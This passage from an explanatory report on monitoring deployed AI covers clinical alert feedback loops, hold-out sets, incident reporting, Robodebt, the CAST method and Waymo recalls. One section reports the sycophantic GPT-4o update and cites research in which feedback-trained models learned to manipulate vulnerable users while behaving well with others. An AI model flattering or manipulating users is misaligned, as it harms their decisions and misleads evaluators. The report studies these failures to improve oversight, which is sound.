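where p is the expected probability. When p is 10%, a finding adds 0.60 and a clear scan subtracts 0.10. When p is 50%, a finding adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising. The chart can show that the AI is reporting more findings than expected for these patients, but not whether the extra findings are correct.

Charts can also track how much people correct the AI. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes a radiotherapy department that charts how far staff adjust the outlines an AI draws on scans. Staff adjusted them somewhat less in routine use than during set-up, though the difference could be chance. They may have come to trust the AI too much, but according to the paper, it is more likely that they took extra care during set-up, when their corrections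 were to serve as the baseline. A drop in corrections can mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have become less careful, and the chart alone can't show which.

More charts also produce more false signals. An ordinary chart gives one about every 370 months, but a hospital that runs 100 charts, for five indicators on each of 20 wards, should expect one about every four months. The hospital needs wider limits or a statistical correction, and both delay the detection of real problems.

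### When success makes the alert look worse

Unless doctors review patients' notes, the hospital's records leave out every deterioration that staff prevent. If treatment prevents half of the 160 that the alert catches, the charts will rest on these figures:

| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations after an alarm | 160 | 80 |
| Deteriorations without an alarm | 40 | 40 |
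| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 14% | 7% |

The control chart would signal a fault as soon as nurses began preventing deteriorations, even though the model hadn't changed. The hospital's main safety claim would also look weaker. If staff reach 140 of the 200 patients in time, and 80 of those recover and drop out of the count, the records show that staff reached 60 of 120. The hospital would calculate 50% instead of 70%, and might switch off an alert that was preventing 80 deteriorations a month.

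Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. As they made treatment more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, although its predictions stayed the same.

Retraining on these records would do more damage. The 1,140 patients with alarms had a 14% risk of deteriorating, but the records show 7%, so a new model would underestimate their risk by half. If it then stopped raising alarms for some similar patients, nurses would stop treating them early and the deteriorations would return. Scotland faced this problem when it updated SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could see the third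 version, and might have been acting on it, while researchers were developing the fourth.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that estimates that certain transplant patients have a 9% chance of surviving severe lung failure. Doctors reserve an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. Once retrained on these deaths, the model estimates that such patients have no chance of survival.

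A model can remain accurate after deployment and still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic that stops offering radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts they will die soon. Those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the patients die sooner than they would have done with it, and the model distinguishes short from long survival even better than before. The paper also considers a simplified setting in which nobody received the treatment before deployment and doctors now give it to high-risk patients. In that setting, a fall in this kind of accuracy means that the model is helping.

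### Selective labels

In some settings, a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, and a welfare office doesn't learn which of the applications it left uninvestigated were wrong. This is called the selective labels problem, and it can make a poor model look good. If officials investigate only the applications a model flags, every wrong application they find will be one the model flagged, so its measured sensitivity will be 100% however many it misses.

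Lakkaraju and others proposed a partial solution in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method, contraction, relies on some decision-makers being stricter than others. In a hypothetical welfare office, two caseworkers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applications. One investigates 300 and the other investigates 100, of which 40 turn out to be wrong. Evaluators let the model choose the 100 most suspicious of the first caseworker's 300, whose outcomes they already know. If 55 of those 100 are wrong, the model has chosen better than the second caseworker. But the method doesn't show how many of the 700 applications that the first caseworker let through were wrong.

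*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods for this problem from Ben-Michael and others, who tried them on a criminal justice case. The office could also investigate a random sample, which would reveal errors that nobody suspects, but it would have to demand bank statements from people who have given no cause for suspicion. If it sampled 80 people and 7% of them deserved investigation, it would find about six cases and needlessly trouble the other 74 people.

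### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, and the high rate makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the model with the smallest error on a fixed set of data. Here the data depend on the model, so the quantity to minimise is

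PR(θ) = average error of model θ on the data that arise when people act on model θ

This is called the performative risk. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, show why stability may not be desirable. Suppose patients have a 50% risk of deteriorating without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and the share that doctors treat equals the predicted risk. If the model predicts 50%, doctors treat half the patients and 30% deteriorate. The retrained model then predicts 30%, so doctors treat fewer patients and 38% deteriorate. After a few more rounds, the prediction settles near 36%. The model now predicts correctly, but almost two-thirds of these patients miss a treatment that would cut their risk by four-fifths.

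Retraining may also never settle. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 40% and nobody below it, a prediction of 50% leads to treatment for all, and 10% deteriorate. The next model predicts 10%, so nobody gets treatment and 50% deteriorate. The predictions keep alternating between 50% and 10%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining does converge if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. The 40% cut-off breaks the second condition, because a tiny change in the prediction can switch treatment on or off for the whole group.

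### Holding out some cases

One remedy is to withhold the AI's alerts for a random group of patients. These patients receive ordinary care, so their outcomes show what happens without the alerts, and developers can safely retrain the model on those outcomes.

Withholding the alert from a group of patients puts them at risk. If the hospital withholds it from 10% of its patients, 20 of them will deteriorate each month. The alert would have caught 16, and treatment would have saved eight of those. Some of the eight may be saved anyway, because nurses notice many deteriorating patients without an alarm. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% at three standard errors, the hospital needs 144 deteriorations in the group, which would take seven months and could harm up to 58 patients. Doubling the size of the group would halve the time but could harm just as many. If the hospital missed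 the fall, about ten more patients a month would be harmed, since the alert would miss 20 more and treatment would have saved half of them. The hospital would therefore be accepting harm to up to eight patients a month to guard against a fall that would harm about ten a month and may never happen.

The case for hold-out groups is stronger in large populations. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about drift and error, the total cost of using hold-out groups grows with N^(2/3), where N is the number of people. A population 1,000 times larger would therefore have only 100 times the cost, whereas the cost of using an inaccurate score grows in proportion to N. They conclude that it can be unethical *not* to hold people out. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin.

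*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing the hold-out set, the patients who go without the model's score. Random selection gives the most representative data, but the patients have not agreed to go without the score. Selecting whole hospitals or areas treats neighbours alike but makes care depend on where people live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model may serve some groups badly. Chislett and colleagues add that even consent may not justify withholding the score from people who could come to serious harm as a result.

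That condition probably rules out a permanent hold-out group for the hospital, because its patients may die within hours. A temporary one is easier to defend during the staged release, while nobody yet knows whether the alert helps, and easier to arrange before staff depend on the alert.

### Modelling the treatment

Evaluators can instead give everyone the alert and estimate what would have happened without it. This avoids withholding the alert from anyone, but the estimate depends on good treatment records and on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

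Ansari and colleagues estimate how many deteriorations the alert prevented from the effect of the treatment and the change in how many patients receive it. They then put those cases back:

corrected sensitivity = 1 − missed ÷ (recorded + prevented) = 1 − 40 ÷ (120 + 80) = 80%

corrected share of true alarms = (80 recorded + 80 prevented) ÷ 1,140 = 14%

If the evaluators wrongly estimate that treatment prevented 60 deteriorations, they get 78% and 12%, which is still much closer to the truth than the raw figures. But the estimate can be further off if doctors give the treatment to patients who are sicker in ways the records don't show. The method also assumes that the alert affects care only through its alarms.

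Another approach gives more weight to patients who resemble the treated ones but did not get the treatment. If doctors treat 90% of a certain kind of patient, each untreated one counts as ten, but at 99% each counts as a hundred, and a few unusual people determine the result. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that this problem becomes more likely as the algorithm becomes more accurate. The method fails altogether if doctors treat everyone.

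They also simulated monitoring for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Charts that ignored treatment were the fastest to detect a decline that affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. Among the charts that accounted for treatment, the best checked whether the model was overconfident about any group of patients. These needed fewer assumptions, but their readings are harder to explain to a doctor than a statement like "the alert catches 80%".

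### Using outcomes that treatment does not alter

The simplest solution, where possible, is to judge the AI by something that treatment can't change. A bleed on a brain scan is there whatever doctors do next, so the distortion largely doesn't affect measurements of AI that looks for bleeds. This solution covers many medical products. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices the FDA has authorised. The main cost is paying experts to check the scans. The paper describes a method that signals when confidence in a result is low, which experts could use to decide which scans to check first.

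The hospital's alert predicts deterioration, which treatment can prevent, so it has no such fixed answer to be checked against. But treatment that follows an alarm doesn't affect patients who never had one. The hospital can therefore count the deteriorations that had no alarm, normally 40 a month. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the count rises to 60, about three standard errors above normal. The count would also rise in a flu season, or if nurses watched patients less closely because no alarm had sounded.

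The doctors' review of notes can separate these causes. Each month 1,060 patients have an alarm and then stay well, and treatment saved 80 of them. A random sample of 200 would contain about 15 of the 80. Scaling up from the sample would typically give an estimate of 60 to 100 patients saved and a sensitivity of 78% to 82%. To keep the reviewers blind to the alarms, the hospital would remove any mention of alarms from the notes and mix in the notes of perhaps 100 patients who had none. Reviewing all 300 sets of notes at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours a month.

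This takes doctors away from other work, and the hospital must protect the privacy of the notes, but no patient loses the benefit of the alert. It is the best of the three remedies for this hospital, but nobody can verify what would have happened to a patient who recovered. Two doctors should read some of the same notes independently, because if they often disagree, the sensitivity figure is less certain than one would expect from the sample size.

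## Reports, overrides, complaints and user ratings

Control charts and reviews of notes cover only what the hospital thought to check. A hospital is unlikely to chart how often an alarm goes to the phone of a nurse who has gone home, but the nurses on the ward will know within a week. People can alert a system's owners to such faults by reporting incidents, overriding the AI, complaining or appealing, or rating its output. Those who do so are rarely a representative sample, so evaluators also have to work out who is not giving feedback.

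### Incident and near-miss reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the American scheme that followed the 1974 crash in Virginia, takes reports of hazards, near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays NASA to run it. The FAA can fine and suspend pilots, but a regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars it from using the reports to enforce its rules, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

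Pilots also have an incentive to report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine or suspend a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, violations that reveal incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Two ASRS analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clear up details. The staff then return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of the report, and destroy the original. Any call has to come before this, because afterwards nobody can trace the reporter. When a report describes a hazard, the analysts alert an organisation that can deal with it, though ASRS has no power to order repairs. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge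 and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for an area in use.

The number of reports does not measure danger. ASRS received about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, although flying became much safer over that period. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic sharply reduced air traffic.

Reporting works less well for medical devices. Manufacturers must report to the FDA within legal deadlines, but reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the database alone can't show how often an event happens, because many events go unreported and the agency doesn't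 know how often people use each device.

Surveys give some idea of how much goes unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* estimates that 45% of health professionals have encountered harm or a similar event linked to a medical device, and that 17% have ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely.

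Hospitals' internal systems have the same problem. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals knew about harm events that the office had already identified. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the 266 events were missing from the hospitals' systems, and that it was unclear whether another 16% were there. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. A hospital that asks its nurses to report "harm from the alert" should therefore give examples, including some in which the patient recovered.

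Reports on AI devices are especially sparse and incomplete. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports for 823 such devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them, possibly because their manufacturers were more diligent about reporting. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. A platform that sends patient alarms to staff had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

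Some faults in AI can't be identified from any single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. The device is badly wrong, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no reason to report it, because one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. Doctors may also quietly ignore a tool they find useless, which few people would think of as a malfunction.

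A sudden rise in reports can be hard to interpret too. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunction or injury in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The system's current owner replies that the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but the reports don't give the number of operations before and after the change.

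The hospital can copy much of ASRS. Someone outside ward management should receive the reports, phone the nurse while memories are fresh, and later say what the hospital changed. The hospital should also promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake, and it shouldn't reward wards for having few reports.

### Estimating what both channels miss

If the hospital has two independent ways of finding events, it can estimate how many it has missed. Suppose that in one year staff report 40 occasions when nobody answered a true alarm in time, while a separate review of the logs finds 60. Twelve events are on both lists. Staff therefore reported 12 of the 60 events that the reviewers found, or 20%. If they reported the same share of all events, their 40 reports are 20% of the total, which must be 200:

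estimated total = staff reports × events found in logs ÷ events on both lists = 40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists contain 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different events, so about 112 are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. With only 12 matches the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be from about 120 to 280 events.

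The method fails if reviewers are more or less likely to find the events that staff report than the events staff don't report. Suppose there were actually 400 events, 100 dramatic and 300 quiet. Staff report 40 of the dramatic events and none of the quiet ones. Reviewers find 30% of the dramatic events and 10% of the quiet ones, or 30 of each, and staff also reported 12 of those 30 dramatic events. The hospital has the same figures as before (40, 60 and 12), so it again estimates 200 events, half the true number.

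The estimate can also be too high. If the reviewers skip half of the 12 cases that staff have already reported, they will list 54 events, six of which match staff reports. The estimate then rises to 360, although the number of events on the wards has not changed.

To prevent this, the reviewers should not see the staff reports. The hospital should also make separate estimates for different kinds of event. In the example with 400 events, the dramatic ones alone give 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100, which is correct, and the hospital discovers that staff reported no quiet ones. It needs another source for those, preferably one that neither staff nor the supplier controls. Cameras on school buses, for instance, recorded traffic violations by Waymo's cars. Removing names, times and bed numbers for confidentiality makes reports harder to match with the logs, so whoever receives the reports should compare the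 two first.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide figures for a rough calculation of this kind in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries, and found 52 in MAUDE and 41 in the notices, with 16 in both. The formula gives about 133 devices with reportable problems, compared with the 77 that appear in at least one source. The true number is probably higher, because a conscientious manufacturer is likely to file in both places. Ren and colleagues also found that both sources missed 22 devices that manufacturers had recalled.

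### Overrides

Every override is feedback from someone who looked at a case and disagreed with the AI. Software can record overrides automatically, so staff don't have to fill in a form. But the log contains nothing from people who accept proposals without reading them or who disagree but aren't allowed to say so.

As with the corrections to the radiotherapy outlines, a low rate may mean good advice or careless checking. Suppose two welfare offices use AI to propose decisions, and caseworkers in each override 3% of them:

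| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 30 | 150 |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong proposals overridden | 27 | 15 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 3 | 135 |

Office A has good AI and attentive staff, while office B has poor AI and staff who catch only a tenth of its errors. Evaluators can tell the offices apart by asking experts to judge a random sample of 100 *accepted* proposals from each. Office B's sample will contain about 14 errors, and office A's will usually contain none. Experts who looked only at the overrides would find half of office B's justified and might conclude that its staff were too suspicious of the AI, when they actually trust it far too much.

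Decision times are easier to collect and can suggest whether people reviewed a case. A caseworker who accepts a long file after three seconds can't have read it, though an experienced nurse may need only a glance at a familiar case. A more informative check is whether people slow down and disagree more often when the AI is wrong, as call workers in Allegheny County did when a fault produced incorrect risk scores.

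Anyone who overrides the AI should be able to give a reason with one tap, such as "the data are wrong" or "I have already treated this patient", and add a comment. The hospital should count unanswered alarms separately, since a nurse who was too busy to respond has not expressed an opinion. Managers should avoid setting a target for the override rate, because staff can meet any target without thinking harder. Developers shouldn't retrain the AI on overrides as if they were correct answers, since half of the overrides in office B were mistakes.

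The rate may also be low because staff have no real choice. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Australia's welfare administration, warned that a new way of calculating debts required staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. An override log would not have recorded her objection, because she objected to the method rather than to one result.

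### Complaints and appeals

Taylor was describing the scheme later known as Robodebt. It used a simple automated calculation, not AI, but its history shows how an organisation can receive correct warnings for years without acting on them. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare office each fortnight.

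Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between January and June, lost their job, and claimed benefits from July to December. Averaging assigns A$1,000 of income to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. They therefore appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, and the system sends them a debt notice.

The tax office wrote to the department with concerns in December 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The royal commission's report, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, said the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". In the Department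 of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in a later government said at least 424 tribunal cases had gone against the use of averaging.

The warnings did not reach everyone whose job was to deal with them. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission she had not read the key 2017 ruling, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than one decision per person per week. The staff had other work, but a few of them could have sorted the decisions by the tribunal's reasons and passed on any that rejected the method itself.

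Averaging continued until the scheme reached the Federal Court in 2019. The Australian Government has since accepted that institutional checks should have stopped it long before then. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which aim to prevent officials from ignoring tribunal decisions again. In March 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated decisions in the public service (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

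People can complain only if they know that something went wrong, and they need time, evidence and some confidence that complaining will help, so many will pay a debt they don't owe. The share of appeals that succeed is therefore a poor estimate of how often the system is wrong. Suppose an office sends 10,000 debt notices, 500 people appeal and 300 win. Although 60% of the appeals succeeded, they show only that at least 3% of the notices were wrong. To learn more, the office has to check a random sample of the other 9,500.

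A single complaint can still be decisive. If an appeal succeeds because the calculation is unlawful, and not just because one person's salary was mistyped, it concerns everyone who received a notice. Staff should therefore sort complaints by cause, and there should be a written rule, set in advance, for what happens when a tribunal rejects the method. For example, the agency might have 30 days to appeal publicly, change the method or suspend it, and someone outside the programme would check that it had done so.

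In the hospital, a patient may have been asleep or confused when nobody answered their alarm. The hospital should tell patients and families that it uses an alert, and check any complaint about slow care against the alert's log.

### User ratings

Ratings are easy to collect, and a popular product can gather millions of them, but the people who reply may not represent all users. One participant in the workshops reported by Rao and colleagues expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Ratings also measure how someone felt at the time, which may have little to do with whether the system helped them. For example, nurses might give top marks to an alert because it rarely sounds, even if it doesn't help them.

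In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 29 April, the company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

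In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

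Before release, the updated model did well on fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the test results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

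The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A good result was therefore likely whether the answers had become more helpful or merely more flattering. As with the hospital's two lists of events, a second source adds little if it misses the same things as the first. The testers' impressions did not depend on users' ratings, so they deserved more weight than they got. This is easier to see in hindsight, though. A company that stopped for every doubt would release very little, and OpenAI doesn't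 say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems like deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and train more on long-term satisfaction than on immediate reactions. These are sensible changes, but both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither includes the test results outsiders would need to check its explanation.

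In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. The models learned to manipulate those users, even when they were only 2% of the total, and behaved well with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another AI model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often that happens in commercial products.

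Later work with real people suggests that ratings would not expose the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had participants talk to an AI about personal conflicts. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the AI again.

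A developer that trains on user ratings should therefore judge the result by other measures. It can ask a random sample of users a week later whether the advice worked, and have experts read conversations without seeing the ratings. If only 2% of users are at risk, a random sample of 100 users has about a 13% chance of including none of them, so the experts should read extra conversations in which users seem distressed or are about to make a serious decision.

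## Finding the cause, changing the system and checking the change

When an alarm goes to the wrong person, a hospital has to find out why before it can choose a remedy. Suppose nurses report that a deteriorating patient waited two hours because the software sent the alarm to a colleague who had gone home. The ward manager could remind everyone to hand over their phones at the end of a shift. That will help if the colleague forgot to hand over the phone, but not if the software takes its list of nurses from a rota that a clerk updates only on Mondays.

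### Tracing an event through the system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for such inquiries called CAST (causal analysis based on system theory). She treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident happens because nothing enforced a safety constraint, such as the hospital's requirement that a nurse examine the patient within 30 minutes of an alarm. Investigators often instead follow a chain of failures back to the first broken part or careless person and stop there.

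Constraints depend on controllers, which may be people, software or organisations. A controller gives instructions and receives feedback about their effect. It acts on a process model, which is its representation of the situation. Accidents can happen even when every part works as its maker intended, because a controller's process model may be out of date or two controllers may give conflicting instructions.

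The investigator first writes down what happened, without explaining it, and draws the control structure, which shows who instructs whom and what feedback comes back. For each controller, the investigator asks what it should have done, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time. The investigator then looks for pressures that affected several controllers at once, such as a rushed launch, and finally makes recommendations.

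The inquiry into the lost alarm might start at the bedside and work outwards. The sensor recorded the patient's pulse correctly, and the model's score was high enough to raise an alarm. The interface sent the alarm to the nurse on the old rota and marked it "delivered", so nobody on the ward had reason to worry. The nurse's phone was in a locker. Under the ward's procedure, nurses hand over patients, but not alarms, at the end of a shift. The hospital's rules make the IT department responsible for the rota, but nobody tells that department when an alarm goes unanswered.

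Each of these findings suggests a change. The best may be to ring every phone on the ward if nobody accepts an alarm within five minutes, because that works no matter why nobody responded. Investigators would probably have missed this option if they had stopped at the nurse's locker.

CAST takes time, relies partly on what people remember and are willing to admit, and doesn't rank the causes it finds. Two careful teams could study the same alarm and recommend different changes, so the hospital still has to test whichever change it chooses.

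### Choosing what to change

The cause determines which cycle of TNO's loop has to deal with the problem. If a nurse forgot a handover, the ward can fix the problem during operation. If the model misreads results from a new blood analyser, the developers have to correct it. If no requirement covers unanswered alarms, the designers have to write one. If the hospital can't afford enough nurses to reach patients within 30 minutes, its board has to decide whether to promise less or give up the alert. A change at too low a level often has to be repeated, like a monthly reminder about phones.

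| Change | When it suits | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Too many false alarms or missed cases | Fewer of one usually means more of the other |
| Retrain the model | Patients or data have changed | Errors on cases it used to get right |
| Redesign the interface | People miss or misread the output | Experienced staff have to unlearn habits |
| Train the staff | People don't know the AI's limits | The effect fades, and new staff arrive |
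| Narrow the operating domain | The fault occurs in certain places or at certain times | The old method, with its own risks, returns there |
| Withdraw the system | The fault is serious and nobody understands it | All the benefit disappears |

Moving the threshold is quick, and the hospital can estimate its effect from stored scores. Suppose a higher threshold would cut the alarms from 1,140 to 840 a month but catch 145 deteriorating patients instead of 160. Nurses would save 50 hours of checking a month. But if they relied on alarms alone to meet the target of reaching 140 patients in time, they could leave only five true alarms unanswered each month instead of 20.

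Retraining is harder to predict because it can change every patient's score. A new model that catches 165 patients instead of 160 may have gained 20 whom the old one missed and lost 15 whom it caught. Nurses who had learned when to trust the alert would have to learn again.

Operators can narrow the operating domain before anyone understands the fault. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted driving the same day at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, with the restriction as an interim remedy while engineers worked on a permanent one. The hospital could similarly switch off the alert on one ward while it investigates, if the ward can go back to the paper score.

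### Checking a change before and during release

A regression test reruns cases that the system already handled correctly, to check that a new version still does. The hospital could keep the records of 500 past patients for this test and add each patient on whom the alert later fails. It should check which patients the new version gets wrong, since the average can stay the same even when the version makes errors on different patients. It should also replace some of the records regularly, because developers who test against the same set many times will eventually fit the model to it.

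If the change affects what nurses see or do, the hospital should also repeat its drills with simulated patients.

The hospital can then agree what result would make it restore the old version, and release the change to a few wards first, as it did with the alert itself. Rolling back a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is often the fastest remedy. But a rollback also removes every good change in the same release, so it helps to release important changes separately. A rollback works only if the old version can still read the current data, and it won't restore nurses' trust in the alarms if the update has damaged it.

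In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to an authorised medical device. This is slow for AI that may need retraining every year. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, and the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release each change, and what results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, including how one change may affect another. The manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application if it follows the protocol and the new version achieves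 the required results.

For the hospital's alert, the plan might allow yearly retraining if the new model catches at least 80% of deteriorating patients in each age group and raises false alarms for no more than 10% of the rest. Extending the alert to the maternity ward would need a new application, because that would change what the device is for.

The manufacturer has to set the pass mark before anyone has seen the new version, as the hospital does with its own thresholds. However, a plan can cover only the changes and risks that someone foresaw. It also covers only the product, so a hospital that installs an approved update still has to test how its nurses work with it.

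### Waymo and the stopped school buses

NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before release, so it usually learns of a faulty update from what happens on the road. In the US, drivers generally have to wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to let children on or off. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety driver stopped for a school bus doing this, then drove around it, close to children getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

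Waymo's engineers were investigating a rise in such incidents that month. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars had long been programmed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

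Leveson's method is designed to find this kind of accident cause. The sensors detected the bus and the car stopped for it, so no part had failed in the ordinary sense. The car had one instruction to wait and another to clear the way. The fix ensured that waiting took priority, which the original design had not done. A regression test that required the car to wait until the bus folded in its arm might have caught the fault before release, if the simulated buses moved and signalled in enough different ways.

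Waymo decided on 30 October to release the fix ahead of its normal schedule. It installed the fix in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event it knew of. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems. No car had to be taken to a garage, because all of them already had the new software. Waymo counted 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

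The school district in Austin, Texas, had independent evidence, because it has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The district's lawyer wrote on 20 November that five more violations had followed. These violations don't prove the fix failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The software version in each car would show which violations involved cars with the fix, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

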